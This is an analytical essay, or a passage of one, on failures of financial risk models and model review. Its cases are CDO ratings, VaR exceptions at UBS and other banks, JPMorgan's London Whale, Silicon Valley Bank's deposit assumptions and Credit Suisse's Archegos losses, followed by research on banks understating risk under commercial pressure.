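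The rating agencies gave CDOs credit for holding bonds from different issuers, but the issuers' mortgage pools had come to resemble one another. The agencies gave better ratings to pools that mixed regions, so issuers mixed them. The credit would have made sense if, for example, Citigroup's mortgages had come mostly from the Northeast and Lehman Brothers' mostly from California. Dealers then put the same bonds into many CDOs. Cordell and colleagues counted 5,496 BBB subprime bonds that appeared in CDOs 36,901 times, either directly or through side bets on the bonds' performance.

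Losses far exceeded forecasts. In early 2007, the consensus was that subprime mortgage pools would lose 3% to 5%. A loss of 8% would wipe out the average BBB bond, and if all the BBB bonds failed at about the same point, every tranche of a CDO made of them would be worthless. Cordell and colleagues estimated that losses would eventually reach $420 billion of the $641 billion in CDOs that dealers had issued, with 71% already incurred by March 2011. The most senior AAA tranches lost 55% on average and the junior AAA tranches 80%, although their rating meant that the chance of any loss was tiny. After the collapse, Moody's replaced its correlation assumption with one two to three times higher, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

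The model was only part of the problem. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared 916 CDOs with the results of a rating agency's own model. The AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than the model implied, and the CDOs with the biggest upward adjustments later did worse. These adjustments were overlays on a model that was already too optimistic, and they made the results even more optimistic. Banks paid for the ratings and could switch to another agency, which may have influenced the adjustments.

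A second rating from another agency would not have helped investors much, because it would mostly have relied on the same assumption. Cordell and colleagues compared AAA bonds by which agencies had rated them and found no significant difference in performance among the largest groups. They took this as a sign that the agencies' models were much alike.

### Value at risk and the calm sample

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a 99% daily VaR of $10 million expects to lose more than that on one trading day in a hundred. Such days are called exceptions. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor, puts the expected number at two or three a year and writes that the risk manager should re-examine the model if there are many more.

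In one common method, the bank applies each day's market movements from the past few years to its current portfolio and finds the loss that the worst 1% of those days would have exceeded. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which years are in the sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a portfolio's daily result follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. The 99% VaR is then $2.3 million. If markets become three times as volatile overnight, the correct figure rises to $7 million. At first the bank will still report about $2.3 million, and its losses will exceed that on 22% of days, or about 14 days in a quarter.

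The estimate catches up slowly. After a quarter of turmoil, a bank that uses the past five years of data would report about $2.9 million, because the 63 bad days are still a small part of its sample. A bank that uses only one year of data would report about $5.3 million, but a year after the turmoil ends, its sample would no longer include any of those days.

*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, listed the exceptions that large banks reported for the third quarter of 2007, when the mortgage crisis reached the markets. The banks used different confidence levels, so each bank's count needs to be compared with the number expected at its own level.

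| Bank | Confidence level | Exceptions expected in a quarter | Exceptions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | about 3 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | about 3 | 5 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | about 3 | 10 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | fewer than 1 | 7 |
| UBS | 99% | fewer than 1 | 16 |

Merrill Lynch admitted that VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and Credit Suisse said it would build higher correlations into its models. By 2008, losses were exceeding VaR even more often. Banks' VaR figures also rose sharply that year, especially in the last quarter, according to Alexander Campbell in *The risk of value-at-risk*. These increases came after much of the damage had happened.

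UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008, or about one trading day in five that year. In its *Annual Report 2008*, which announced a net loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs, the bank explained that its model used five years of past data and so responded slowly to a burst of volatility. That was true, but UBS had chosen the five-year period itself. The 2007 exceptions were also its first since 1998, as FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported. A correct 99% model should have produced about 20 exceptions in the eight full years between. If exceptions are independent, the chance of having none is about one in 500 million. The bank's VaR was evidently far too high for years before it became far too low. Years without exceptions are easy to mistake for good risk management, and a reviewer would have needed unusual persistence to challenge them.

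A bank can fail even if its model produces the expected number of exceptions. Lehman Brothers had exactly as many as a correct model would produce, and it went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, another article in Risk, concluded that supervisors could not use exceptions to predict which banks would fail. A daily VaR covers trading losses over one day, but not the risk that a bank runs out of cash or cannot sell its assets at a reasonable price.

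After the crisis, regulators made banks hold capital against a second VaR fitted to a year of stress, but banks still counted exceptions against the ordinary one. In March 2020 the pandemic hit markets after a calm year. US share prices fell by about a third in less than five weeks, and banks again had many exceptions. Under the international capital rules, a bank with more than four exceptions in a year must hold more capital against its trading losses. When banks passed this preset threshold, supervisors in Britain and the euro area softened the effect, partly because they didn't want banks to pull back from trading in the middle of a panic.

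Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has made a similar argument since the early 2000s. He argues that traders create part of market risk themselves, and create more of it when they use similar models, whereas VaR treats that risk as independent of what traders do.

If a bank has a $430 million position and a VaR limit of $10 million, it is just within its limit at a daily volatility of 1%. If the volatility estimate rises to 1.25%, the bank has to sell about $86 million to get back under the limit. One such sale would barely move prices. But if twenty banks hold similar positions and use similar models, they all try to sell in the same few days, and their sales total about $1.7 billion. Prices fall, which raises the next volatility estimate, and the banks have to sell again. Together they make the market riskier, even though each bank follows its risk limit correctly.

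It is difficult to say how much of the turmoil in 2008 or 2020 came from this loop, since there was also plenty of bad news in both years. But the loop makes models harder to review, because a backtest on calm years contains no forced selling by other banks. A model can pass that test and still be badly wrong in a crisis. The reviewer also has to ask who else holds the same position, and what their models will lead them to do if prices fall.

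### What could a reviewer have known at the time?

Defenders of the mortgage models usually argue that nobody could have known house prices would fall across the whole United States. The economist Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues made a careful version of this argument, which Rajan and colleagues discuss. Gerardi's group argued that market participants could have worked out how strongly foreclosures would respond to a fall in prices, but could not have anticipated the fall itself.

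This seems a fair defence of people who failed to predict the date and depth of the fall, but a weaker defence of the models. Rajan and colleagues gave their model the true house prices and it still forecast too few defaults. Kiefer and Mayock got a similar result with better data. The forecasts also failed for loans from 2004, even though the national house price index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. A reviewer could have noticed that lenders had changed how they chose borrowers, but she could not have known how many extra defaults that would cause. Rising prices would also have made her look wrong for several years.

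The defence is weakest for CDOs, because they could get into trouble even if house prices did not fall. A 2005 study by Lehman Brothers, a large dealer in mortgage securities, concluded that new BBB subprime bonds risked a downgrade if house price growth slowed to 5% by the end of that year, according to Cordell and colleagues. Their cushion against losses was large enough only if prices kept rising by somewhere between 5% and 8% a year for the life of the bonds. Dealers issued almost two-thirds of the CDOs in the Philadelphia study after that warning, in 2006 and 2007.

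Cordell and colleagues go further and say that everything about the CDOs was public and "knowable at any time", which is slightly overstated. They needed specialist software to trace the bonds, the trustees' reports were inconsistent, and ten of the CDOs disclosed no details of their assets. An ordinary investor could not have repeated the exercise. But people could see that a product once made of many kinds of loan now consisted mostly of one kind without tracing 36,901 placements, and the rating agencies, at least, knew what was in the CDOs they rated.

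A shortage of data is a better excuse. Luo, Tang and Wang (2009), in *CDO (Mis)Pricing*, simulated a model with a hidden factor common to all borrowers, like the bad year in the invented example. They found that the model would have reduced the amount of AAA debt, provided that the modeller had adequate historical data. Subprime bonds had only a short history, so even a better model might have missed the true correlation. However, a reviewer who knows that an estimate comes from a short, calm period can insist on seeing what happens if it is doubled, and for a senior tranche the result would have been alarming.

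Similarly, reviewers could have foreseen some causes of the VaR failures but not others. No reviewer could have predicted a pandemic in early 2020, or how many other banks would be selling at the same time in 2008. But the length of the sample was in the model's documentation, and a reviewer could have used a spreadsheet to work out how slowly a five-year window would respond.

At Moody's, Witt proposed examining a few CDOs down to the mortgage securities inside them, to check whether the firm's assumptions about AAA CDOs were consistent with its assumptions about AAA mortgage bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that his superiors approved the project, but that a contractual disagreement prevented him from buying the software he needed and he never did the analysis.

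## What happened when reviewers and risk staff had warnings in hand?

Witt never ran his check at Moody's, so nobody there had to decide how to respond to the result. Staff at three banks did have warnings months before the losses, because a risk measure had exceeded a limit each bank had set for itself. JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion when a single client defaulted in 2021, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Investigators with access to internal documents later worked out who had known about the warnings and what they had done.

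### JPMorgan Chase and the London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) had the job of managing the bank's excess cash while keeping risk low, according to FA Magazine's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*. A team in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank described these trades as a hedge. One trader, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that people in the market nicknamed him the London Whale.

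The fullest account is *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The portfolio's face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. In mid-January 2012, the Chief Investment Office's value-at-risk (VaR) exceeded its limit by enough to push the whole bank over its own VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Risk staff notified the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and he approved their request to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month.

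The ordinary response to a breached VaR limit is to cut the position until VaR is back under the limit. That would have been fairly cheap in January, since by the bank's figures the portfolio lost only about $100 million that month. Dimon or the head of the CIO could have ordered the cut, and the risk staff could have declined to request a higher limit. But the staff expected VaR to fall anyway, because the CIO was about to introduce a new model.

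An analyst in the CIO had built that model, so the unit that had broken the limit was also designing the model used to check compliance with it. He had never built a VaR model before, according to the JPMorgan management task force that investigated the losses. The bank's Model Review Group, separate from the CIO, had to approve the model before anyone could use it. In an email, someone in the CIO urged keeping up the "pressure" on Model Validation.

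The reviewers noticed that the calculation ran on spreadsheets, with staff copying figures by hand from one to another, and described the process as error-prone. They also had little evidence about how well the model worked, because they required only limited backtesting and relied on test results that the CIO supplied. Although they could have refused approval, they approved the model on 30 January and attached action plans for the CIO to automate the calculation. The CIO never completed the plans, and the task force found that nobody on either side had followed them up. Under the new model, the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach.

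SR 11-7 was nine months old at the time. A supervisor who opened the file in February would have seen that a reviewer had found a fault and required a remedy, which looks like effective challenge. The supervisor would have learned otherwise only by asking whether anyone had carried out the remedy.

The task force later found an arithmetic error in the spreadsheets. To measure how far a rate had moved, the analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet instead divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. If a rate rose from 1.00% to 1.10%, for example, the spreadsheet would give a rise of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The error probably halved the volatility in the affected calculations and so lowered VaR. The task force could not say by how much, so it would be wrong to blame the error for the whole $66 million drop.

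JPMorgan said it changed the model because the old one overstated risk. CIO staff believed this, and upcoming international capital rules gave them another reason to replace it. The view was reasonable, since UBS's VaR had been far too high for years before 2007. If a bank never corrects a model that overstates risk, its traders will also learn to ignore the limits. One way to test the view in January was to count how often the portfolio's losses had exceeded the old VaR. If the old model overstated risk, losses should have exceeded its 95% VaR on clearly fewer than one day in twenty. The CIO did not have the data for extensive backtesting, and the reviewers approved the new model without it.

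Events that spring did not support JPMorgan's view. On 10 April the CIO estimated a loss of about $400 million in a single day, six times the new model's VaR and three times the old model's. One day's loss can't settle the question, since VaR is not a limit on losses on the worst days. But in May the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average first-quarter VaR from $67 million to $129 million.

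The portfolio also breached limits other than VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisory thresholds between January and the end of April. By April, the portfolio's sensitivity to small changes in the price of credit risk was more than 1,000% over its limit. Staff raised limits, criticised the risk measures or left the breaches unresolved, while the traders kept buying until late March.

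The clearest warning came at the beginning of March from another JPMorgan model, the comprehensive risk measure, which estimated how much a portfolio could lose in an extremely bad year. It put that loss at $6.3 billion for the CIO's portfolio. The CIO's chief market risk officer said the numbers looked like "garbage", partly because they were two to three times the earlier ones. The eventual loss was within about $100 million of the $6.3 billion estimate.

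That closeness is partly luck, because the measure describes a loss that should occur about once in a thousand years and was not a forecast for 2012. The risk manager was right to suspect a mistake when the number tripled, but the portfolio had also roughly tripled. That growth was an obvious way to explain the increase without an error in the measure, and it was very worrying for the bank. He could have compared the two increases before deciding whether the problem was in the measure or the portfolio.

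The OCC, which supervised JPMorgan's main bank, received reports showing the VaR breaches and the change of model. Its examiners did not follow up on them, according to the Senate subcommittee.

By the time the head of the CIO told the traders to stop, the positions were too large to unwind easily. JPMorgan's figures showed a loss of $719 million for the first quarter, and losses had passed $6.2 billion by the end of September. The bank still made a record profit of $21.3 billion that year, according to its announcement, *Third Consecutive Year of Record Net Income*. Its board halved Dimon's pay. The task force criticised CIO managers for failing to report the problem to their superiors, and found that Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told", as CFO magazine reported. In January 2013 the bank also accepted formal orders from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, according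 to its regulatory filing.

### Silicon Valley Bank and its loyal depositors

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the deposits of young technology companies, which had a lot of cash in 2020 and 2021. It put much of this money into long-term bonds while interest rates were near zero. Such bonds lose value when rates rise, because new ones pay more interest.

Banks often measure this risk by estimating how much their equity (the value of what they own minus the value of what they owe) would fall if rates rose by a set amount. The estimate depends on how long depositors will stay. A customer who leaves money in a low-interest account for years saves the bank from borrowing at the new, higher rate, which offsets some of the loss on the bonds. There is almost no offset if the customer withdraws the money next week. The modeller therefore has to choose a duration for the deposits, roughly the number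 of years the bank can count on them at the old rate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank has $100 billion of bonds with a duration of five years, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Interest rates then rise by one percentage point. (Multiplying each amount by its duration and by 1% gives the approximate change in value.)

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Fall in equity |
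|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 32% |
| 4 years | $5.0 billion | $3.6 billion | 14% |
| None, because depositors leave at once | $5.0 billion | None | 50% |

If the bank's limit is a 25% fall, it can end a breach by changing "2" to "4" in the model, without selling any bonds.

A Federal Reserve (2023) review led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, described a very similar case at SVB, covering the period from 2017 until 8 March 2023, two days before the bank failed. SVB had exceeded its long-term interest-rate risk limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, just as rates were starting to rise, it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and some analysis of its own. This change lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

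Barr's team judged the new assumption poorly supported. SVB's deposits had grown very quickly, so the bank had little data on how the new customers would behave. Its customers were also unusual, and depositors tend to leave sooner when they can earn more elsewhere. A scorecard fitted to years of low unemployment has the same problem, except that SVB adopted its optimistic assumption after conditions had begun to change.

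SVB's managers knew about the breaches and could have sold bonds or bought hedges that gained value when rates rose. Instead they removed existing hedges, partly because they worried about income if rates fell. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022.

Supervisors also knew of many problems at SVB. Examiners issued a formal finding on its interest-rate modelling in November 2022, and they planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk but had not finished when it failed. By then SVB had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and did too little about the weaknesses they identified. In a separate September 2023 report, the Fed's inspector general found that examiners should have looked more closely at how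 rising rates would affect the bank's bonds.

On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. It was then the second-largest bank failure in American history, according to Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse*. Early estimates put the cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16 billion to $20 billion.

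People disagree about why the warnings had so little effect. Barr said supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*). He attributed this partly to "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy", which bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called both the most interesting conclusion and the most nebulous. He also blamed a loosening of the rules for medium-sized banks after 2018. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* objected that the Fed was playing down inflation and its own rapid interest rate increases.

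The breaches started in 2017, before either the looser rules or the higher rates, and for years they seemed to do the bank no harm. The rate increases were certainly the change that caught SVB unprepared. SVB also relied heavily on deposits too large for insurance to cover in full, as Shearman's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* pointed out. Customers with uninsured money have the most reason to leave at the first bad news, which made it especially hard to defend the assumption that deposits had a long duration.

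### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, the family office of former New York hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, bet on share prices through swaps with several banks. If a share rose, the bank paid Archegos the gain, and if it fell, Archegos paid the bank the loss. Credit Suisse, one of these banks, bought the shares to cover its side of each swap, so it would lose money only if the shares fell and Archegos could not pay. To protect itself, it required a deposit called initial margin.

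Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents the findings of the law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated the losses for the bank's board. In 2019, Archegos asked for lower margin on its swaps, and the bank cut the standard rate from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. The cut was defensible at the time because most of the swaps were bets that shares would fall, which partly offset the shares Archegos held elsewhere in the bank. The bank's tests showed that the combined margin would be almost three times the bank's exposure under severe stress.

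The assumption that the two sets of bets would offset each other held for less than a year. By the end of February 2020 the combined portfolio leaned heavily towards rising prices, and by May even the swaps leaned slightly that way. Staff saw this straight away because they were producing a special weekly report to track that balance. Credit Suisse never restored the old margin rate, although it had the contractual right to demand more margin at short notice and to end the swaps on any day.

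Margin also shrank as share prices rose, because the bank fixed each deposit in dollars when the swap began. A $5,000 deposit on a $25,000 position gave a margin of 20%, but if the position rose to $30,000, the same deposit covered only 16.7%. Archegos's swaps usually ran for two years, and the underlying shares were rising fast. By September 2020, the average margin on its swaps was 5.9%.

Potential exposure was one of Credit Suisse's two main measures of what a client's default might cost. It was an estimate of the largest likely loss, leaving out the worst 5% of outcomes. Archegos had a limit of $20 million, but its potential exposure rose from zero on 20 March 2020 to $203 million three weeks later and $528 million in August.

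Staff did not take these numbers seriously because some of the model's readings had been wrong. In January 2020 the bank had replaced its exposure model, but the version intended for equity swaps was not ready, so it used a simpler one as a stopgap. Many clients' readings jumped. Staff traced some of the largest changes to bad data and faulty calculations, and they came to distrust the measure for every client. The analyst who covered Archegos called the process of checking a reading "frustratingly long".

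The other measure did not have this problem. It estimated the loss if share prices fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones. The estimate for Archegos reached $828 million on 22 July 2020, against a limit of $250 million. At the end of August, the head of the business's own risk team asked to use a milder scenario, with falls of 20% and 30%. He argued that Archegos held shares in big companies that were easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The independent credit risk department agreed. The estimated loss under the milder scenario was still nearly twice the limit.

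Both scenarios probably understated the danger, because all shares in a market fell together in them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client has bet $10 billion on a few companies rising and $10 billion on the whole market falling. If everything falls 30%, the two bets cancel out, but if only those few companies fall 30%, the client loses $3 billion. Archegos added bets against the market when Credit Suisse complained about its breaches, which improved the readings but did little to reduce the concentration.

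At least one person, the credit risk analyst, saw most of this at the time. On 1 September he told the business that his department was "beyond full" with Archegos's bets on rising prices at the existing margin. Two days later he wrote to his supervisor that the business's risk team was "run by a salesperson learning the role", and that the people he trusted to stand up to clients had left. The head of that team had spent years in sales and marketing, where Archegos had been one of his clients. The supervisor agreed that the team was not doing enough. When they pressed the team again, they heard that it was making progress. On 9 September the business renewed $78 million of Archegos's swaps for two more years, still at a 7.5% margin.

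The bank had also had a similar loss in March 2020, when another hedge fund, Malachite, defaulted and cost it $214 million. Internal auditors found that staff had paid too little attention to early breaches, that fixed margins had been too low, and that nobody had used the bank's right to demand more. The same credit risk analyst covered Malachite and Archegos. In response, Credit Suisse created a committee of senior executives to look at risky clients, and Archegos was on the agenda of its first meeting on 29 September. The papers showed a potential exposure of $395 million and a stress loss of $921 million, against revenue of $9.7 million so far that year. The committee asked the credit risk staff to report any changes and to bring Archegos back at a future meeting. It set no deadline and did not discuss Archegos again for more than five months.

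Meanwhile, the bank moved the swaps to a subsidiary with a higher tolerance for stress losses, and Archegos promptly exceeded that tolerance too. In January 2021 the credit risk department lowered Archegos's credit rating but also recommended raising its potential exposure limit to $50 million. The bank's guidance allowed at most $10 million for a fund with that rating. The department also doubled the stress limit to $500 million.

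The real remedy was dynamic margin, which the bank would recalculate as the portfolio changed. In February 2021 software engineers told the head of the business's risk team that Archegos would owe another $3 billion if he applied the rules that already governed its other holdings. Paul, Weiss found no evidence that he passed this figure on to the credit risk department. He had an analyst draw up looser rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and sent them to Archegos on 24 February. Archegos ignored them. Earlier that month, the credit risk staff had suggested asking Archegos for $1 billion, and the business had replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business".

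The committee met again on 8 March. It gave the business a couple of weeks to move Archegos to dynamic margin and decided that the bank should ask for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the following week. Between 11 and 19 March, with the approval of both risk teams, the bank returned $2.4 billion in trading gains that Archegos had left on deposit and asked to have back. Archegos's largest holding, ViacomCBS, started to fall on 22 March. Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion on 25 March, Archegos could not pay, and the bank declared it in default the next day.

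An extra $3 billion in margin in February would have covered more than half of the eventual loss, if Archegos had paid it. If Archegos had taken its swaps to a rival instead, which the business was trying to prevent, Credit Suisse would have avoided the $5.5 billion loss. But the credit risk analyst worried that several banks might raise margins at once and force Archegos to sell everything. Acting in February might therefore have set off the crash early, though Archegos's positions with the bank were smaller the previous autumn, when he first asked for higher margins.

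Credit Suisse accepted the findings on the day it published them. The British and American regulators were also sharply critical, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, an article in Risk. The British regulator found that the London executives responsible for the business had handed their duties to colleagues in New York through a service agreement. The business had one head in New York and another in London, and neither thought he was responsible for American swap clients.

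### What each reviewer lacked

The people in these cases each had some of the expertise, independence and standing that they needed.

| | Expertise | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's model reviewers | Recognised an error-prone process, but missed the error | Separate from the CIO, but relied on its test results | Could refuse approval; set conditions that nobody enforced |
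| Federal Reserve examiners at SVB | Found the weak modelling, but underestimated the danger | Separate from the bank | Had legal powers, but used them slowly |
| Credit Suisse's business risk team | Led by a former salesman | Part of the business | Set margins and dealt with the client |
| Credit Suisse's credit risk analyst | Understood the portfolio and the weakness of the business's risk team | Separate from the business | Could object and propose limits, but senior staff did not back him |

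The two rows for Credit Suisse are the most instructive. The bank's staff collectively had everything that effective challenge requires, but no one person had both the analyst's judgement and the former salesman's contact with the client. The bank could truthfully have told an examiner that it had an independent risk department, experienced analysts and a team with the authority to raise margins.

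Expert review also fails in different ways. More careful testing would have helped at JPMorgan, where a reviewer might have found the spreadsheet error in a few hours by redoing the calculations. At SVB, the doubtful assumption about customers was easy to find, but it was hard to judge how wrong it might be because nobody had seen those customers during a rapid rise in interest rates. An independent expert could have shown that the evidence was thin, but could not have supplied the correct number.

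A separate reporting line did not guarantee independent judgement. JPMorgan's reviewers worked outside the CIO but largely assessed evidence that came from it. Credit Suisse's credit risk department gradually adopted the business's arguments as its own. In autumn 2020 the department itself asked for a temporary increase in the permitted stress loss, arguing that a sudden rise in margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship". These three inquiries can't establish how often commercial pressure influences reviewers and risk staff who report separately from the business.

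The most common gap was in standing, and it was more a matter of follow-through than of formal authority. JPMorgan's reviewers required automation, the Fed's examiners issued findings, and Credit Suisse's committee adopted an action plan with a named owner. In each case, they left the work to others and did not stop the risky activity while they waited. In the two weeks before Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse allowed it to add another $1.48 billion of net bets on rising prices, although at a higher margin.

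### Was detection the weak point?

Paul, Weiss wrote that Credit Suisse's staff had "all the information necessary to appreciate the magnitude and urgency" of the risk. If the same was true at all three banks, they needed people who would act on that information, and better models would not have saved them. That conclusion has a lot of truth in it but is too simple in a few respects.

Before a disaster, staff have to pick out the serious warnings from many false alarms, whereas an inquiry afterwards starts from the warnings that turned out to be right. In October 2020, Credit Suisse's internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits in the trading business. New trading or changes in collateral had caused 180 of these, which had been open for an average of 47 days, and market movements had caused the other 824, which had been open for an average of 100 days. Almost none of the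 breaches can have led to a loss anywhere near the size of the one from Archegos. A person who treated every breach as an emergency would have been wrong nearly every time, and the bank would have needed many more staff to investigate them all.

Archegos was easy to distinguish from other clients. Its potential exposure in August 2020 was 26 times the limit. From November 2019, staff included it in a weekly report to senior managers on the four to six clients that most deserved attention. In March 2021 the committee learned that Archegos had $20 billion of swap exposure, compared with $5 billion for the next-largest client. Whatever was wrong with the exposure model, Archegos also stood out on the stress measure and in the size of its positions, which required no model.

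The banks did not know some important facts. Archegos had told Credit Suisse that its holdings at other banks were similar, but not how large they were, and Paul, Weiss thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about their extent. Nobody at SVB expected depositors to withdraw $42 billion in a day. JPMorgan's reviewers did not know about the error in the spreadsheet. These gaps made the losses larger or harder to foresee. They do not explain the decisions at JPMorgan in January 2012, SVB in April 2022 or Credit Suisse in August 2020, because each bank already had a reading over its limit by then.

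The banks were most alike in how they responded: each changed the measure while it was over the limit, and none of the changes reduced risk. JPMorgan introduced a model that halved VaR, SVB assumed that its depositors would stay longer, and Credit Suisse switched to a milder scenario. An honest expert might have accepted their reasons. Models do sometimes overstate risk, and a reviewer who refused every downward revision would soon be seen as obstructive. The timing should still have made reviewers more demanding, since a unit in breach obviously benefits from a lower number and has little reason to look for mistakes in it.

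At JPMorgan and SVB, poor responses to warnings also made the problems harder to detect. After 30 January 2012, a JPMorgan manager who looked only at VaR would have seen a portfolio comfortably within its limit while the traders were tripling its size. SVB's revised model likewise gave the impression that the bank had dealt with its interest-rate risk. Someone who arrived at either bank a month later would have had to find the problem again with a less sensitive model.

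So all three banks had detected enough to justify some action, although not enough to predict the losses. Some possible steps were also very cheap. On 3 September 2020, Credit Suisse's IT staff proposed a $150,000 change to a data system that would have let the bank recalculate margin as Archegos's shares rose. The bank would still have needed Archegos's agreement to use it. Nobody funded the change, and emails suggest that the head of the business's risk team next asked about it on 16 March 2021, ten days before the default.

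## Why do reviewers give way to commercial pressure?

Suppose the trading business wants to launch a new pricing model on Monday, and the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the model contains a fault that would cost the bank $500 million. Three months of extra testing would find any such fault, but the delay would cost $10 million in lost business. The expected loss from launching without the tests is 5% of $500 million, or $25 million, which is more than the cost of the delay, so the bank should wait.

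The reviewer's own costs are different. If she blocks the launch, the head of trading will certainly be angry, and she expects to lose about $20,000 in bonus. If she approves the model and it fails, the developers, the head of trading and a committee will have approved it too. She puts the chance that anyone blames her at one in five and the damage to her career at $200,000, so a failure would cost her $40,000 on average. With a 5% chance of failure, her expected cost from approving the model is only $2,000.

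| | Cost of blocking | Average cost if the model fails | Worth blocking if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | $10 million | $500 million | 2% |
| The reviewer | $20,000 | $40,000 | 50% |

Nobody has to threaten the reviewer or ask her to lie. If she blocks twenty models like this one, the extra testing will on average find nothing in nineteen of them, and people in the business will remember those nineteen. The example leaves out conscience, and many reviewers would block the model anyway because they want to get the answer right. But if pressure like this affects behaviour, banks should underestimate risk mainly where a low estimate benefits them most, a prediction that economists have tested.

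### Banks' own estimates of risk

International capital rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much of their lending they must fund with shareholders' money rather than borrowed money. The main input for a business loan is the bank's estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year. Under one version of the rules, a bank needs about €519,000 of capital for an unsecured €10 million loan if it estimates this chance at 0.38%, and about €609,000 if it estimates it at 0.54%.

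Several banks often share one large loan, and *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared their risk estimates for the same borrower in the same quarter. These estimates, which US supervisors collect from each bank, ought to be similar. The study covered fifteen banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the banks sharing each loan, and another's were 69% above it.

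Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates of default risk. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower on average, compared with a median estimate of 0.7%. The link was stronger for large loans, which affect a bank's capital more, and for private companies, which outsiders know little about. The study compares the banks' estimates with each other, not with actual defaults, so it can't show which bank was right. Some of the fifteen banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital.

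*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared German banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. From 2007, German banks could start using their own models to determine their capital requirements, one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, therefore, two banks lending to the same company might both estimate its chance of default, but only one bank's estimate would affect that bank's capital requirement. Across the 45 banks that adopted the new system, estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital requirements.

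The gap between forecast and actual defaults was widest among the loans the banks rated safest. In the safest quarter, the banks forecast that 0.06% of borrowers would default within a year, and about 0.53% did. If the banks had used actual default rates throughout, they would have needed roughly €34.7 billion more capital, or 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans.

Reviewers would have had trouble seeing this by comparing the same borrowers' estimates from one year to the next, because Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate for an existing borrower when its loan moved to the new system. The error was mostly in new loans. In 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loans outside the new system showed no such difference.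 According to the study, the error most likely came in through judgement. Models can include a loan officer's view of a company's management, for instance, and an officer can leave out bad news without changing the formula.

Trading risk offers a cleaner test, because a correct 99% VaR model should produce exceptions at the same rate whether the bank is cautious or reckless. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted exceptions at 16 large banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank whose equity had fallen by one standard deviation (a typical-sized move in the data) had about 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter. The average for all banks was 0.54 a quarter.

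The obvious objection is that a crisis both destroys capital and makes models fail. At UBS, for example, a five-year data window would have produced a run of exceptions in 2008 even if everyone involved had been honest. Begley and colleagues allowed for shocks that hit all banks in a given quarter and for lasting differences in skill between banks. They also compared banks on either side of the threshold for a penalty, which comes with a fifth exception in a year. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just under it. Exceptions cluster, so some difference was to be expected, but one this large is hard to explain by clustering alone. However, few of the study's 497 observations can have been that close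 to the threshold.

A bank can also lower its VaR through choices that each look reasonable. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk differs systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the data history, and that banks with little equity choose less conservative methods. A reviewer might accept each choice on its merits, so to catch the problem she would have to notice that they all lower VaR.

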